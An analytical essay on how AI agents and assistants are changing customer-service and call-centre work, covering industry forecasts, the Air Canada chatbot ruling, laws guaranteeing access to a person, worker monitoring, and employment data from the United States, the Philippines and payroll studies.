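Forecasts by Forrester and Gartner influence managers, but both firms sell advice to the companies whose behaviour they predict. Ball predicted in October 2024 that companies would shrink by not replacing people who left. This part of his forecast has held up fairly well, since Klarna and Salesforce both say they shrank mainly this way. He also expected outsourcing companies to be hit hardest. Klarna and the Commonwealth Bank did cut back on contractors, and the Philippine outsourcing industry has lowered its job target for 2028, but that industry still grew in 2025.

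Gartner predicted in 2022 that machines would handle one in ten agent interactions by 2026 and that this would cut labour costs by $80 billion. Klarna and Salesforce have automated several times that share of interactions, but they are enthusiastic adopters, so their results can't be generalised to the industry. The predicted saving is even harder to check because it depends on what companies would have paid without AI. In 2025 Gartner predicted that half the organisations expecting large cuts in service staff would abandon those plans by 2027. The Commonwealth Bank's reversal fits this forecast, but Salesforce went ahead with its cut.

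In January 2026, Gartner forecast that by 2030 each enquiry resolved by generative AI will cost more than $3, which is more than many offshore workers cost per enquiry today, according to HRD. In the invented call centre, one person can deal with 100 simple contacts in a day, so at $3 each the AI would be cheaper only if that person cost the employer more than $300 a day. That is a much greater obstacle to replacing workers in Manila than in Stockholm. However, the comparison assumes that AI prices rise or that the AI takes on longer and harder cases. In 2023, the software company Verint claimed that an automated answer saved more than $5 compared with a human one, according to Silicon Republic. Verint sells such systems, so its figure probably overstates the saving.

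In a Gartner survey of 321 customer service leaders, 91% reported pressure from their superiors to introduce AI in 2026. That pressure makes it easy to cut staff too early, because the savings in wages appear within weeks, while the repeat calls, complaints and lost customers come later. Siemiatkowski described this mistake in his remark about cost.

### Customers who want a person

Employers bring people back partly because customers dislike machines, though the strength of that dislike varies widely. In a Gartner survey of 5,728 customers in December 2023, 64% said they would rather companies did not use AI in customer service, and their main worry was that reaching a person would become harder. Answers to such a general question reflect memories of bad chatbots as much as anything else, and customers may act differently when a machine offers to help.

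In *Machines vs. Humans* (2019), Luo, Tong and colleagues report a field experiment in which more than 6,200 customers of a Chinese financial company were randomly assigned a sales call from either a person or a voice chatbot. When customers were not told it was a machine, the chatbot sold as much as the company's proficient workers and about four times as much as its inexperienced ones. When the same chatbot disclosed at the start of the call that it was a machine, purchases fell by almost 80%. Customers who were told hung up sooner and considered the chatbot less knowledgeable and less empathetic.

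The penalty for disclosing the AI was smaller when the disclosure came at the end of the call, and among customers who already had experience with AI. The effect of experience matters more, since an honest company shouldn't hide the machine and far more people have used AI now than in 2019. A sales call is also a hard test because the company wants something from the customer, who loses nothing by hanging up. Someone asking about a refund wants an answer and may put up with a machine to get it quickly.

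Other evidence also suggests that people do not always prefer a human to AI. When Jabarian and Henkel let job applicants choose their interviewer, 78% picked the AI. Gartner's 2026 survey found that customers turned to outside tools such as ChatGPT far more readily than to companies' own chatbots, which suggests that many object more to bad company chatbots than to AI. Embarrassment can also lead people to prefer AI, as some church staff expected it would for visitors afraid to ask a stupid question. However, Alibaba's customers gave low ratings to the chats that its AI agent finished.

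Customers may accept a machine when they ask about a delivery date but resent it when they dispute a debt. Siemiatkowski's answer is to let AI handle basic service and offer people as a "VIP" service, while also promising a human connection to everyone who wants one. These two promises are difficult to keep together, because a VIP service isn't open to everyone, and a customer with little money and a complicated problem may not get it.

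### Who pays for a wrong answer

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* arose from an answer given by the chatbot on Air Canada's website. Jake Moffatt had asked about reduced fares for bereaved travellers after his grandmother died in 2022, and the chatbot replied that he could buy a ticket and apply for the reduction within 90 days. Another page on the site stated that the airline did not give the reduction after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

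Moffatt took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims. According to Silicon Republic, Air Canada argued that the chatbot was "responsible for its own actions". The tribunal rejected this in February 2024, holding that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, whether on a fixed page or from a chatbot, and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. It found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation because the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and Moffatt had reasonably relied on it. The airline had to pay him C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

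The decision doesn't bind other courts, but its reasoning is ordinary. A company would also be liable for a clerk's careless answer, so the ruling gives human staff no special advantage. It rejects the idea that a company can keep the savings from a chatbot while customers pay for its errors.

Whether that cost makes employers bring people back depends on how often errors result in a payment. If one in 1,000 of the invented centre's 4,200 automated daily contacts ends with a payment of C$650, the bill is about C$2,700 a day, or C$74 for each of the 37 posts saved. That is less than a day's wage in Canada. At one in 250, the bill is nearly C$300 per post and could wipe out the saving. Most customers never claim, so the real bill for a hotel or a parcel company is probably far smaller. For a mortgage lender, a single wrong answer may cost more than a year's wages, and having a person check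 it first is cheap by comparison.

### Laws that require a person

Some governments want to make the choice for employers. Three measures show how different their aims can be:

| Measure | Main requirement | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Keep Call Centers in America bill, United States | Employers notify the Labor Department before moving call-centre work abroad; those on a public list lose federal grants and contracts | Not law. No vote in committee by mid-2026, and it lapses if Congress does not pass it before its term ends on 3 January 2027 |
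| Directive 2023/2673, European Union | Customers buying financial services online can ask for a person | National rules have had to apply since 19 June 2026 |
| Customer service law, Spain | Large companies and basic services must offer a person on request and answer 95% of such calls within three minutes | Passed in December 2025, with a year for companies to adapt, which ends in late December 2026 |

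The EU right to talk to a person applies before the customer signs a contract, but afterwards only "in justified cases". Someone choosing a loan can insist on talking to a person about what the chatbot just explained, but a borrower with a routine question about next month's payment may have no such right.

Spain's law goes further, because it covers ordinary complaints and enquiries and sets a time limit. It won't require many extra workers at a large centre. By the usual queueing formulas, a centre with enough five-minute calls to occupy 100 people needs about 105 people to answer 95% of calls within three minutes, and about 108 to meet the industry's common target of answering 80% within 20 seconds. Companies that already meet the common target can comply without hiring anyone. The law mainly affects companies that wanted to run a telephone line with no staff. California's 15-minute rule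 will mainly affect the same kind of company from January.

There is a good case for guaranteeing customers a way to reach a person. A company that makes customers deal with a chatbot saves staff time by using up customers' time, and customers usually discover this only after they have bought something. They are slow to leave over bad service when switching is a nuisance, as it is with banks and energy suppliers. The people worst affected are those with an unusual problem, a disability or little confidence with technology, and there may be too few of them for the company to notice if they leave.

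One argument against the rule is that all customers pay for the staff through prices, including those who would be happy with the machine. A company can also comply without helping the customer, by providing a person who has a script and no authority to grant a refund. In Alibaba's trials, technical handovers to a person went well, but company rules still limited what that person could offer, and none of these laws changes such limits.

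The American bill is harder to defend as protection against AI, because it sets financial penalties for moving work abroad but not for automating it. An employer that faces a penalty for moving 300 jobs to Manila has one more reason to buy an AI agent instead. The bill would also require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them to a worker in the United States on request. Supporters can reasonably argue that taxpayers shouldn't fund companies that export jobs, and a public list would at least show where call-centre jobs have gone.

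## What the remaining human job consists of

Even where laws like Spain's guarantee that customers can reach a person, an AI agent handles the contacts it can finish, and staff receive the long, unusual and angry ones. This makes the average contact that reaches a person harder, even if customers' problems stay the same. In the invented call centre, the average length of these contacts rose from 6.4 to 8.4 minutes.

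A trial at a real company implies a similar change. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes how the company randomly assigned support customers to its old rule-based bot or a new AI agent. The agent raised the share of automated conversations from 63.3% to 80.8%, which cut the share left to staff by 48%. But staff time per conversation fell by only 34%. If that figure is an average over all conversations, including automated ones, those that reached a person became about 26% longer:

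length after ÷ length before = (1 − 0.34) ÷ (19.2 ÷ 36.7) ≈ 1.26

Staff may have spent some of the extra time reading what the agent had already written. Few studies measure such extra time, so *RehearsalBench* (2026), which simulates changes to a call centre using a bank's records from 1999, assumes that calls take up to 90 seconds longer after a voice agent fails. It also assumes that the agent is as likely to resolve a long call as a short one, so it leaves out any tendency for the calls passed to people to be longer or shorter than average.

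Customers with simple problems can also arrive angry, because the bot has wasted their time. A South Korean trade union federation's research institute surveyed 168 call-centre workers in autumn 2025, according to Lee (2026), in *S. Korea*. Average daily complaints rose from 8.55 before AI to 10.08 afterwards. 63.1% of workers had received complaints caused by the AI, and 60.8% said their working conditions had got worse. The 18% rise in complaints is only a rough indication, because the survey has no comparison group and a union institute has an interest in the result.

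Employers could also automate some of the unpleasant customer contacts. *Artificial Intelligence, Emotional Labor, and Service Operations* reports two randomised field experiments in loan collection, where a company used AI agents for emotional labour, the work of showing the feelings a job requires. The company did not tell borrowers they were dealing with a machine, so the results may not hold where companies must disclose this.

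### Easy questions as rest

Some workers enjoy the simple questions that managers tend to describe as drudgery, just as some of the church volunteers enjoyed the welcome desk. A question about opening hours takes a minute, and the customer usually says thank you. It may also give the worker a chance to recover from the previous call.

The best evidence for this comes from a crisis hotline. Polly Kang, David Daniels and Maurice Schweitzer analysed nearly 2 million text conversations that 14,383 trained volunteers had over five years, according to Knowledge at Wharton's *A Simple Intervention That Can Reduce Turnover*. The hotline assigned conversations at random, so chance determined which volunteers got long runs of hard ones. These runs made volunteers disproportionately likely to quit, while long runs of easier conversations reduced quitting by a smaller amount.

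The size of the effect may be quite different in a call centre, because a billing dispute is much less upsetting than a conversation with someone in crisis, and a paid worker can't leave as easily as a volunteer. But automation makes long runs of complex contacts far more common. In the invented centre, the chance that any given five contacts in a row are all complex rises from 1% when 40% of contacts are complex to 16% when 69% are. The centre could break up these runs by sending some simple contacts to workers who have just had several hard ones, but it would have to automate slightly less.

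Fortune (2026) makes a similar argument from a University of Texas study in which short, undemanding pauses raised productivity and lunch breaks lowered it. The study was about pauses, so applying its findings to easy tasks is a guess. *Assessing employment and labour issues implicated by using AI* (2025) gives the example of people who work with data, for whom cleaning data can be a break from more demanding work.

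Some evidence also suggests that losing repetitive work is a relief. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* reports a study of 1,488 full-time American workers. Those who used AI to offload repetitive tasks were less stressed, according to McGraw Hill's *Is AI Productivity Prompting Burnout?* (2026). But an office worker who hands a tedious report to AI may be able to choose what to do next, while a call-centre worker gets the next call in the queue.

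Surveys differ on whether service staff want harder work. Gartner found that 60% of staff did not want more complex tasks (reported in Outsource Accelerator, *AI adds burden on customer service agents, experts warn*). But Calabrio, which sells software to contact centres, surveyed more than 500 people who work in them and reported that morale was improving as conversations became more complex (reported in Lagonsin, 2026, *Contact centres report rising morale but AI doubts grow*). Both findings could be right, particularly if the people who most disliked the change had already left.

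### The expertise theory

Harder work doesn't necessarily pay better. Autor and Thompson (2025), in *Expertise*, argue that automation's effect on pay depends on which tasks it removes. They assume that each worker in an occupation must do all the tasks that machines do not. They also rank tasks by expertise, so that someone qualified for one task can do easier ones but not harder ones.

Automating an occupation's expert tasks lowers its pay, because people with less training can then enter it, while automating the inexpert tasks raises pay, because fewer people are qualified for what remains. The theory therefore predicts that an occupation's pay and employment, relative to the rest of the economy, will move in opposite directions.

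To test this, Autor and Thompson compared official descriptions of American occupations from 1977 and 2018 and identified the tasks that had disappeared or appeared. They scored each task's expertise by how much its description used rare words from a single field, such as plumbing or ornithology, rather than everyday words. They then compared the changes in 303 occupations with pay and employment between 1980 and 2018.

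Two kinds of clerk illustrate the result. Computers took over routine work in both occupations:

| Occupation | Work that remained | Jobs, 1980 → 2018 | Real hourly pay, 1980 → 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping, accounting and auditing clerks | Solving problems that need training | 1.62m → 1.11m | $13.07 → $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | Counting, weighing and stocking | 0.54m → 1.48m | $14.30 → $12.43 |

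Accounting clerks' pay rose by 39% while almost a third of the jobs disappeared. Inventory clerks' pay fell by 13% and their number nearly tripled. Thompson gives taxi drivers as another example in an MIT Sloan article. Satellite navigation replaced their knowledge of local streets, which led to lower wages and many more drivers.

The same pattern appears across the 303 occupations, but occupations that lose tasks also tend to shrink, whatever expertise those tasks required. Autor and Thompson also assume that the elasticity of demand for an occupation's output is above 1. They acknowledge that there may be fewer accounting clerks because employers needed only so much accounting, rather than because too few people were qualified. Limited demand is an especially plausible explanation for an in-house help desk with a fixed number of customers.

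### A call-centre worker and a receptionist

The theory predicts that the two main uses of AI in call centres will have opposite effects on workers. An AI agent that takes the simple questions should raise pay and make the job harder to enter, while an AI assistant that supplies expert answers should lower pay and make the job easier to enter. Many companies use both, and the predicted effect then depends on whether AI removes more of the simple work or more of the expert work.

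It is also unclear whether calming an angry customer counts as expertise. It takes skill but requires no certificate, and employers may believe that almost anyone can do it. Pay would rise only if employers found that people who do it well were scarce and had to compete for them. The task would probably score low on Autor and Thompson's vocabulary measure, since everyday words are enough to describe it. A worker's day could therefore become much harder for the same wage.

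An AI agent might take over a corporate receptionist's phone calls and appointments, leaving the receptionist to greet visitors, sign for parcels and hand out badges. Autor and Thompson treat greeting customers as something almost anyone can do, so they would expect this receptionist's relative pay to fall and more people to qualify for the job. But more applicants wouldn't create more jobs, because the lobby would still need only one person at the desk.

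A receptionist in a doctor's office might be left with billing problems and frightened patients. If that work requires more training, the theory predicts higher pay. Many receptionists work in healthcare, so average pay for the whole occupation could stay the same even if pay rose in clinics and fell in lobbies.

There is little evidence on actual pay. In *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including customer support and office clerks. They found no effect on earnings or hours two years after ChatGPT's launch, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. The study shows that tasks can change well before pay does, but its results are for 2024, before most of the recent progress in voice agents.

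How an employer calculates pay may matter sooner than the supply of expertise. Taobao's service workers are remote gig workers whose base pay depends on how many chats they resolve, according to Wang and colleagues' study of Alibaba's AI agent. If contacts lengthened as much as in the invented call centre and the rate per contact stayed the same, hourly pay would fall by about 24%. This didn't happen in Alibaba's trial, because the chats the AI agent wasn't allowed to try became slightly shorter. The risk remains for anyone on piece rates whose easy work disappears.

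Targets cause a similar problem for salaried workers. Nearshore Americas quotes a specialist who says outsourcing companies should expect longer calls and fewer calls resolved at the first attempt. If the invented centre kept its old average of 6.4 minutes as a target, a typical worker would exceed it by two minutes even though they had not slowed down.

### Monitoring and control

AI also changes how closely managers can watch their staff. Virginia Doellgast of Cornell, Sean O'Brady of McMaster University and colleagues worked with the Communications Workers of America, a trade union, on a 2023 survey of nearly 3,000 of its call-centre members. Salaam gives the union's account of the results in *Written Comments for AI Insight Forum on Workforce*. Most respondents said that automated feedback tools, which can judge a worker's tone and pace during a call, worsened their stress. Greater use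 of AI tools was associated with faster work, more discipline based on monitoring and lower job satisfaction. But tools for training and for finding product and customer information were associated with higher satisfaction.

These are correlations among members of one union. Employers that already push their staff hard may be more likely to buy monitoring software, and if so, part of the stress would come from their general approach. The difference between types of tool is more informative than the overall result, because a general dislike of AI would not easily explain it. The difference also fits Brynjolfsson and colleagues' finding that attrition was lower among newer workers with an AI assistant.

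In an interview with Isaacs (2026), in *Angry callers, complex calls*, O'Brady says managers used to discuss a particular bad call with a worker, and the union could point to a good record over the year. Now managers can search transcripts of every call for mistakes, including those of someone they want to dismiss for another reason. As a rough illustration, suppose a worker handles 1,000 calls a month and makes a mistake in 1% of them. A manager who listens to five calls has about a 5% chance of hearing a mistake, while software that checks every transcript could find all ten.

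O'Brady also says that many of these workers take medication and that more of them are going on stress leave, but he gives no figures in the interview. He blames both the monitoring and the greater share of complicated calls and angry callers, and nobody has separated the two effects.

Managers can use the same software quite differently. Partnership on AI's *Major Themes and Findings* describes some employers that used automated feedback only for coaching, so workers could ignore bad suggestions, and others that used it in performance evaluations. Workers who could use their own judgement felt more in control of the quality of their service. For *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace*, Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe (2026) interviewed 34 telecoms call-centre workers in Britain and Greece. These workers blamed management and business models more than the technology.

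Even helpful tools can add work. *Customer Service Representative's Perception of the AI Assistant* (2025) draws on interviews with 13 workers at a Chinese power company's call centre. The assistant reduced typing and memorising, but added burdens of learning, compliance and psychological pressure. One worker quoted in the Korean survey report spends an extra hour after each shift on call records.

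Some unions have negotiated limits on monitoring. O'Brady mentions restrictions on using performance data for discipline, and one agreement that bans keyword searches of calls. His team also studied cases in Germany and Italy where employers may monitor teams but not individual workers. Such rules stop an employer from using every mistake on a hard call against an individual worker, but they don't make the calls easier.

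Causal evidence on strain is scarce, both in call centres and in other workplaces. *Artificial intelligence-driven work systems and employee burnout*, a systematic review, found 43 suitable studies, only three of them randomised. An employer could run a better test by giving some workers a normal mix of customer contacts and others only the hard ones, then comparing sick leave and resignations after a year.

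### Supervising and correcting the machine

Automation also creates new tasks. Workers may watch several AI conversations at once and take over those that go wrong. Others check transcripts for mistakes or correct the knowledge base, the documents the AI takes its answers from. Workers who chat with customers online also have to convince them that they aren't talking to a bot, as *Digital Emotional Labor* found from observations and interviews at service centres.

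Alibaba provides the clearest number for how many workers supervise AI. If its roll-out after the trial reached all of Taobao's support staff, about 38,000 people took on this task. It was a small part of the job, since workers in the study averaged about 34 chats a day, counting days off, and only about two were eligible for the AI agent.

In a Gartner (2026) survey of 321 service leaders, 85% said they were adding tasks to front-line jobs and 75% were moving staff into new roles within the service department. The survey also found that 63% were reducing front-line staff by not replacing people who leave. These percentages count leaders, so a leader who gave two people a new duty counts as much as one who retrained 2,000. The Danish study also found new tasks in AI oversight and integration. Neither result shows how many service workers spend most of their time on these new tasks.

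Reviewing the AI agent's work probably can't occupy everyone whose old tasks disappear. In the invented call centre, the agent resolves 4,200 contacts a day and frees 15,000 minutes of staff time. Reviewing 2% of those contacts, at five minutes each, would keep about one person busy. To fill all the freed time, staff would have to review 3,000 contacts a day, or 71% of those the agent resolves. A company that needed that much checking would have little reason to keep the agent.

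Supervision can also be tiring. McGraw Hill reports that in the study of 1,488 workers, mental strain rose sharply among those who had to constantly supervise several AI systems. The study covered workers in general, so it may not predict the strain of watching two or three customer chats. But customer-service supervisors also have to take over some conversations after the customer has become angry, and Alibaba's workers put less effort into those conversations.

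### Learning without easy questions

Beginners also learned the job by answering simple questions. A new worker could answer fifty questions about delivery dates while learning the company's software, then move on to refund disputes a few weeks later. In the invented call centre, the only simple questions that still reach staff are those the AI agent failed to resolve, so beginners no longer get ordinary ones to practise on.

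Job advertisements suggest that employers are changing junior work, although they don't show what happens to training. Wang and colleagues studied American advertisements and found that employers adjusted senior hiring mainly by advertising a different mix of jobs, which accounted for 70.8% of the change in exposure to generative AI. For junior jobs, changes to the tasks also mattered. Whatever the cause, some newcomers seem to face different tasks as well as fewer openings.

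Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant helped beginners in technical support learn faster. It also improved workers' English, particularly outside the United States. An assistant can therefore replace some of the practice that beginners used to get from simple questions.

That study doesn't fully answer the objection, because it tested an assistant that helped workers, not an AI agent that took over their easy chats. Alibaba's trial of an assistant is closer, since a chatbot had already handled some of the easy questions. The weakest workers' ratings improved there too. But the chatbot of early 2024 left many problems that a current agent could solve, so beginners there may still have had plenty of easy practice.

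Employers can keep some simple contacts for training new staff. If the invented centre lost and replaced 30% of its 123 staff each year, and gave recruits only simple contacts for their first two months, it would have about six trainees at a time, answering 600 simple contacts a day. The AI agent could have handled most of those, so the centre would need nearly four extra posts, about a tenth of the 37 that automation saved.

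That seems a reasonable cost for keeping a supply of experienced staff, but a company that trains workers may lose them to a competitor that doesn't. Practice calls with a simulated customer would be cheaper. They could teach recruits the software and the refund rules, though the first real angry caller may still be a shock.

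## What employment figures show

Companies that shrink by not replacing people who leave, as Klarna and Salesforce say they did, issue few redundancy notices, so researchers have to detect these job losses by counting workers. Recent counts show fewer customer service workers in the United States and in call centres worldwide, but more in the Philippines. Such counts can show that jobs were lost but not why, and they are almost useless for detecting whether tasks have been reallocated.

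### Customer service jobs in the United States

The United States had 130,180 fewer customer service representatives in May 2025 than a year earlier, a fall of 4.8%, according to the government's annual survey of employers. Total employment rose by 0.8%. Bloomberg Tax's *US Is Starting to See Heavy Job Losses* (2026) reports that this was the second year of heavy losses in several occupations that the Bureau of Labor Statistics had flagged as exposed to AI.

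As a group, however, the 18 flagged occupations lost only 0.2% of their roughly 10 million jobs, or about 20,000. If customer service lost 130,180, the other 17 must have gained about 110,000 between them. Exposure alone therefore doesn't explain why customer service lost so many jobs.

The fall doesn't mean that 130,180 people were dismissed. Some of the posts were probably vacancies that employers never filled. A support engineer who moves to contract renewals, as one did at Salesforce, also leaves the count while still working for the same company. Changes take time to show up in the survey, because each year's estimate combines six rounds of questionnaires spread over three years.

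Not all customer service representatives work in call centres. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, retailers employed 17% of them in 2024, insurers 12%, and business support services, which include companies that answer calls for others, 8%. Employment in the occupation can fall without any use of AI, for example when a retail chain closes the service counters in its shops.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial intelligence, information technology, and employment, 2024–34* (2026) forecast that the number of customer service representatives would fall by 153,700 over the decade, partly because AI would make office workers more productive. The number fell by 85% of that amount in the first year alone. *The Contact Center Workforce Just Hit Its 2034 Forecast, Nine Years Early*, a blog post by the AI vendor Simple AI, slightly overstates the decline. It compares 2,595,750 workers,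 a figure that matches the employer survey, with a forecast that also includes the self-employed. Counted the same way as the forecast, there were 2,666,000 representatives in 2025, already very close to the roughly 2.64 million forecast for 2034 but still slightly above it.

The August 2026 projections start from the lower 2025 level and expect the decline to continue slowly:

| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Projected jobs, 2035 | Change |
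|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | 2,524,100 | −5.3% |
| Receptionists and information clerks | 947,500 | 931,600 | −1.7% |
| Computer user support specialists | 750,600 | 724,400 | −3.5% |
| Order clerks | 78,900 | 65,100 | −17.5% |
| All occupations | 170,280,800 | 176,198,500 | +3.5% |

The Bureau of Labor Statistics does not list hotel desk clerks, tour guides or library staff among the 30 occupations with the largest projected job losses. The smallest loss on that list is about 13,200 jobs, so any projected loss of hotel desk clerk jobs should be no more than 5%. Smaller occupations could lose a larger share of their jobs without making the list, since 13,200 jobs is 18% of all library technician jobs.

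Order clerks mostly take down what a customer wants, which an AI agent can do from start to finish, while receptionists also have to be at the desk. The ranking in the table is therefore plausible, but the size of the changes is much less certain. If customer service kept losing 4.8% of its jobs every year, it would shrink by 39% in ten years instead of the projected 5.3%, though one bad year is a poor basis for a ten-year forecast. The BLS advises readers to pay more attention to the direction and relative size of its projections than to the precise values.

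### Call-centre jobs worldwide

Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026, estimates that call centres worldwide employ 5.3% fewer people than at their peak in December 2023. Revelio, which sells workforce data, compared headcount at the end of each quarter with headcount a year earlier. Of 70 such comparisons since 2009, only the latest eight showed a fall, and the most recent fall was the steepest.

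The decline in call-centre employment began in high-income countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In middle-income countries, call-centre employment used to rise and fall with other office and administrative work. After ChatGPT's launch in November 2022, it stalled or fell while the rest of white-collar employment kept growing. A general slump in office hiring is therefore an unlikely explanation, but the decline could still have causes specific to call centres, such as overhiring during the pandemic.

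Revelio builds its data largely from online professional profiles and job advertisements. Workers without a profile don't appear directly, and many call centre workers may not have one. Someone who loses a job may also leave it on their profile for months, which would make a recent fall in employment look smaller than it was. Revelio can correct for these gaps only by making assumptions about who is missing.

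The advantage of Revelio's worldwide total over a national one is that offshoring alone should not reduce it. When an American company moves 300 jobs to Manila, the United States loses 300 jobs but the worldwide number stays the same. The move would still look like a loss of jobs if workers in Manila were less likely to have an online profile than the Americans they replaced.

Revelio also tracked where call-centre workers in middle-income countries went after they left. Only 10.8% moved into technical support, software and data jobs, or "customer success" (helping business clients use a product well). Median pay rose by 7 to 13% in those moves. Half went to other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay.

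These moves are weak evidence about AI, because people left call centres in large numbers long before chatbots. *Where Will Call Center Workers Go?*, an essay based on a long-running American survey, found that about 8% of the people surveyed had worked in a call centre at some point, but only 1.3 to 1.7% did at any one time. Most stayed briefly and never returned. About half went next to sales or miscellaneous white-collar work, about the same share as in Revelio's data. The two groups come from different countries, but the similarity suggests that many of the moves in Revelio's data were ordinary ones for call-centre workers.

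Such moves may be getting harder. Other customer service and office jobs are exposed to the same software, so people who leave a call centre may face more competition for them. In poorer countries, the jobs most exposed to automation are often entry-level office posts that gave women and young people a start, according to a working paper from the International Labour Organization, the UN's labour agency, that Revelio cites. Data on job moves also leave out the applicants whom call centres no longer hire.

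### The Philippines and offshoring

Philippine call centres and related business services employed 1.68 million people in 2025, up from 1.62 million a year earlier, according to the industry's association. The association projects about 1.73 million for 2026 (Quiambao, 2026, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*). Revelio's total can still fall if other countries lose more jobs than the Philippines gains.

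Job growth also doesn't rule out that AI has displaced some workers there. In The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026), the economist J.C. Punongbayan points out that companies can cut some posts while adding others, and that hiring might have been faster without automation, neither of which would show in a national total.

Employment figures may also miss some job losses. Philippine employers can put workers on "floating status" for up to six months, which suspends their work without ending their employment. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports allegations that the outsourcing company TTEC did this to at least 1,500 call-centre workers, which former employees blamed on the loss of a contract with the American telephone company Verizon. If employers still report these workers as staff, the industry's total of 1.68 million is too high, but a few thousand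 people would make little difference.

In July 2026 the association for the wider outsourcing industry cut its employment target for 2028 from 2.5 million to between 1.85 and 2.14 million. The low end is below the 2025 level. According to Quiambao (2026), in *PH outsourcing sector targets higher-value services amid AI shift*, the association said that growth would depend less on adding workers and more on the value each one creates. The targets don't really show such a shift:

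| | Workers | Revenue | Revenue per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 1.90m | $40.0bn | $21,100 |
| Original target for 2028 | 2.50m | $59.0bn | $23,600 |
| New target for 2028, low end | 1.85m | $43.3bn | $23,400 |
| New target for 2028, high end | 2.14m | $50.5bn | $23,600 |

The association now expects a smaller industry than in its original plan, but with almost the same revenue per worker. If it expected AI to let far fewer Filipinos handle the same business, its forecast of revenue per worker should have risen. The new figures suggest that it expects the industry to win less business. AI could still be the reason, because an American company that automates half its calls has fewer left to send to Manila. According to Punongbayan, part of the cut looks like a correction of ambitious expectations. Reaching the original target would have required employment to grow by about 9.6% a year,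 compared with 3.7% in 2025.

American politics may also be reducing demand for Philippine call-centre work. The Keep Call Centers in America bill and proposals from the Federal Communications Commission, the American telecoms regulator, could lead companies to postpone expansion in the Philippines before any new rule takes effect. Anyone looking only at Philippine hiring might mistake this for an effect of AI.

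In the United States, by contrast, an analyst might blame AI for jobs that moved abroad. The Philippines gained about 60,000 of these jobs in 2025. Even if all of them had come from the United States, they would account for less than half of the 130,180 customer service jobs the United States lost over roughly the same period. But other countries take American calls too, so we can't tell from this comparison how much of the fall was due to AI.

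Automation and offshoring also overlap. The AI assistant at the American software company described earlier improved workers' English, particularly outside the United States. If software like this makes foreign workers easier to hire for American customers, AI has helped to move jobs abroad without automating them. American workers lose their jobs either way, but only automation reduces the total number of people needed to answer customers' questions.

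Torsten Slok, the economist who expects cheaper service to increase demand, cites falling unemployment as evidence that AI hasn't displaced offshore workers. The rate fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India between 2021 and July 2026, according to Fortune. These rates cover whole economies, so they are too broad to show whether AI displaced offshore workers, and both countries were still recovering from the pandemic in 2021. EnterpriseAM's *The decoupling of revenue and headcount* reports that four large Indian companies shed more than 42,000 staff in two years, a figure often used to argue that AI has displaced these workers. But those companies mainly provide IT services, so it is weak evidence about people who answer customers' calls.

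### Young workers on American payrolls

Payroll records are more detailed than national totals because they show workers' ages and when employers hire them. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) use records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms that together employ over 26 million workers. Their main sample covers 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that ADP served continuously from January 2021 to June 2026. They sort occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect.

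They found no widespread displacement. Total employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed occupations. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. Relative to the less exposed jobs, that is a shortfall of

1 − (0.89 ÷ 1.10) ≈ 19%

For every 1,000 people of this age that exposed occupations employed in November 2022, they employed 890 in June 2026. If employment had kept pace with the less exposed occupations, the figure would have been 1,100. About half of this 19% gap is therefore a fall in employment, and the other half is growth that didn't happen. The gap was 15% in July 2025, and there was no comparable gap among experienced workers.

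The gap arose because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs. Compared with young workers in less exposed jobs, those already in exposed jobs did not become more likely to leave or lose them. This fits with companies shrinking by leaving vacancies unfilled.

Growth in less exposed occupations made up for most of the lost jobs, so total employment in this age group fell by only 1.9%. The people who found work in other occupations may not be the ones who would have been hired in the exposed ones, so this isn't task reallocation. The shift resembles the one that occurred when young women became typists instead of telephone operators, although the records don't follow individual applicants.

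Customer service shows the same age pattern. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab, which updates the results every month, reports noticeable declines in customer service representatives aged 22 to 25 and 26 to 30, and growth in every older group. ADP's sample includes only firms that survived the whole period, and such firms tend to grow faster than average, which may explain why the older groups grew despite the 4.8% national fall. The sample also has too few small firms, shops and hotels, so it is a poor guide to employment at many reception desks.

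Brynjolfsson and his co-authors also used data on how people use Anthropic's Claude models. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where users tend to hand over whole tasks, and didn't fall in the same way where users mostly work on tasks with the AI. This distinction resembles the one between AI agents and AI assistants, but the data come from individual users' conversations and don't show what software employers have installed.

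Base pay changed little, even though employment diverged. So far, this is some evidence against the large pay changes that the expertise theory allows for. But base pay excludes overtime and bonuses, and a bonus tied to the number of solved cases can matter a great deal to a support worker.

### Other explanations for the gap

AI-exposed jobs differ from other jobs in many ways, and any of these could have reduced hiring. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen therefore compared the most exposed fifth of occupations with the least exposed fifth, and then adjusted for other characteristics. The ranges below follow from their standard errors:

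| Adjustment | Difference in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Rough 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| None | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Suitability for remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of graduates | −9 points | −19 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Interest rates are an obvious possible explanation because they began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT appeared. Adjusting for them makes almost no difference to the results. The jobs most sensitive to interest rates tend to be in fields such as construction, where AI can do little of the work. But the measure of sensitivity is based on data from before 2020, so it may not reflect how the 2022 increases affected office jobs.

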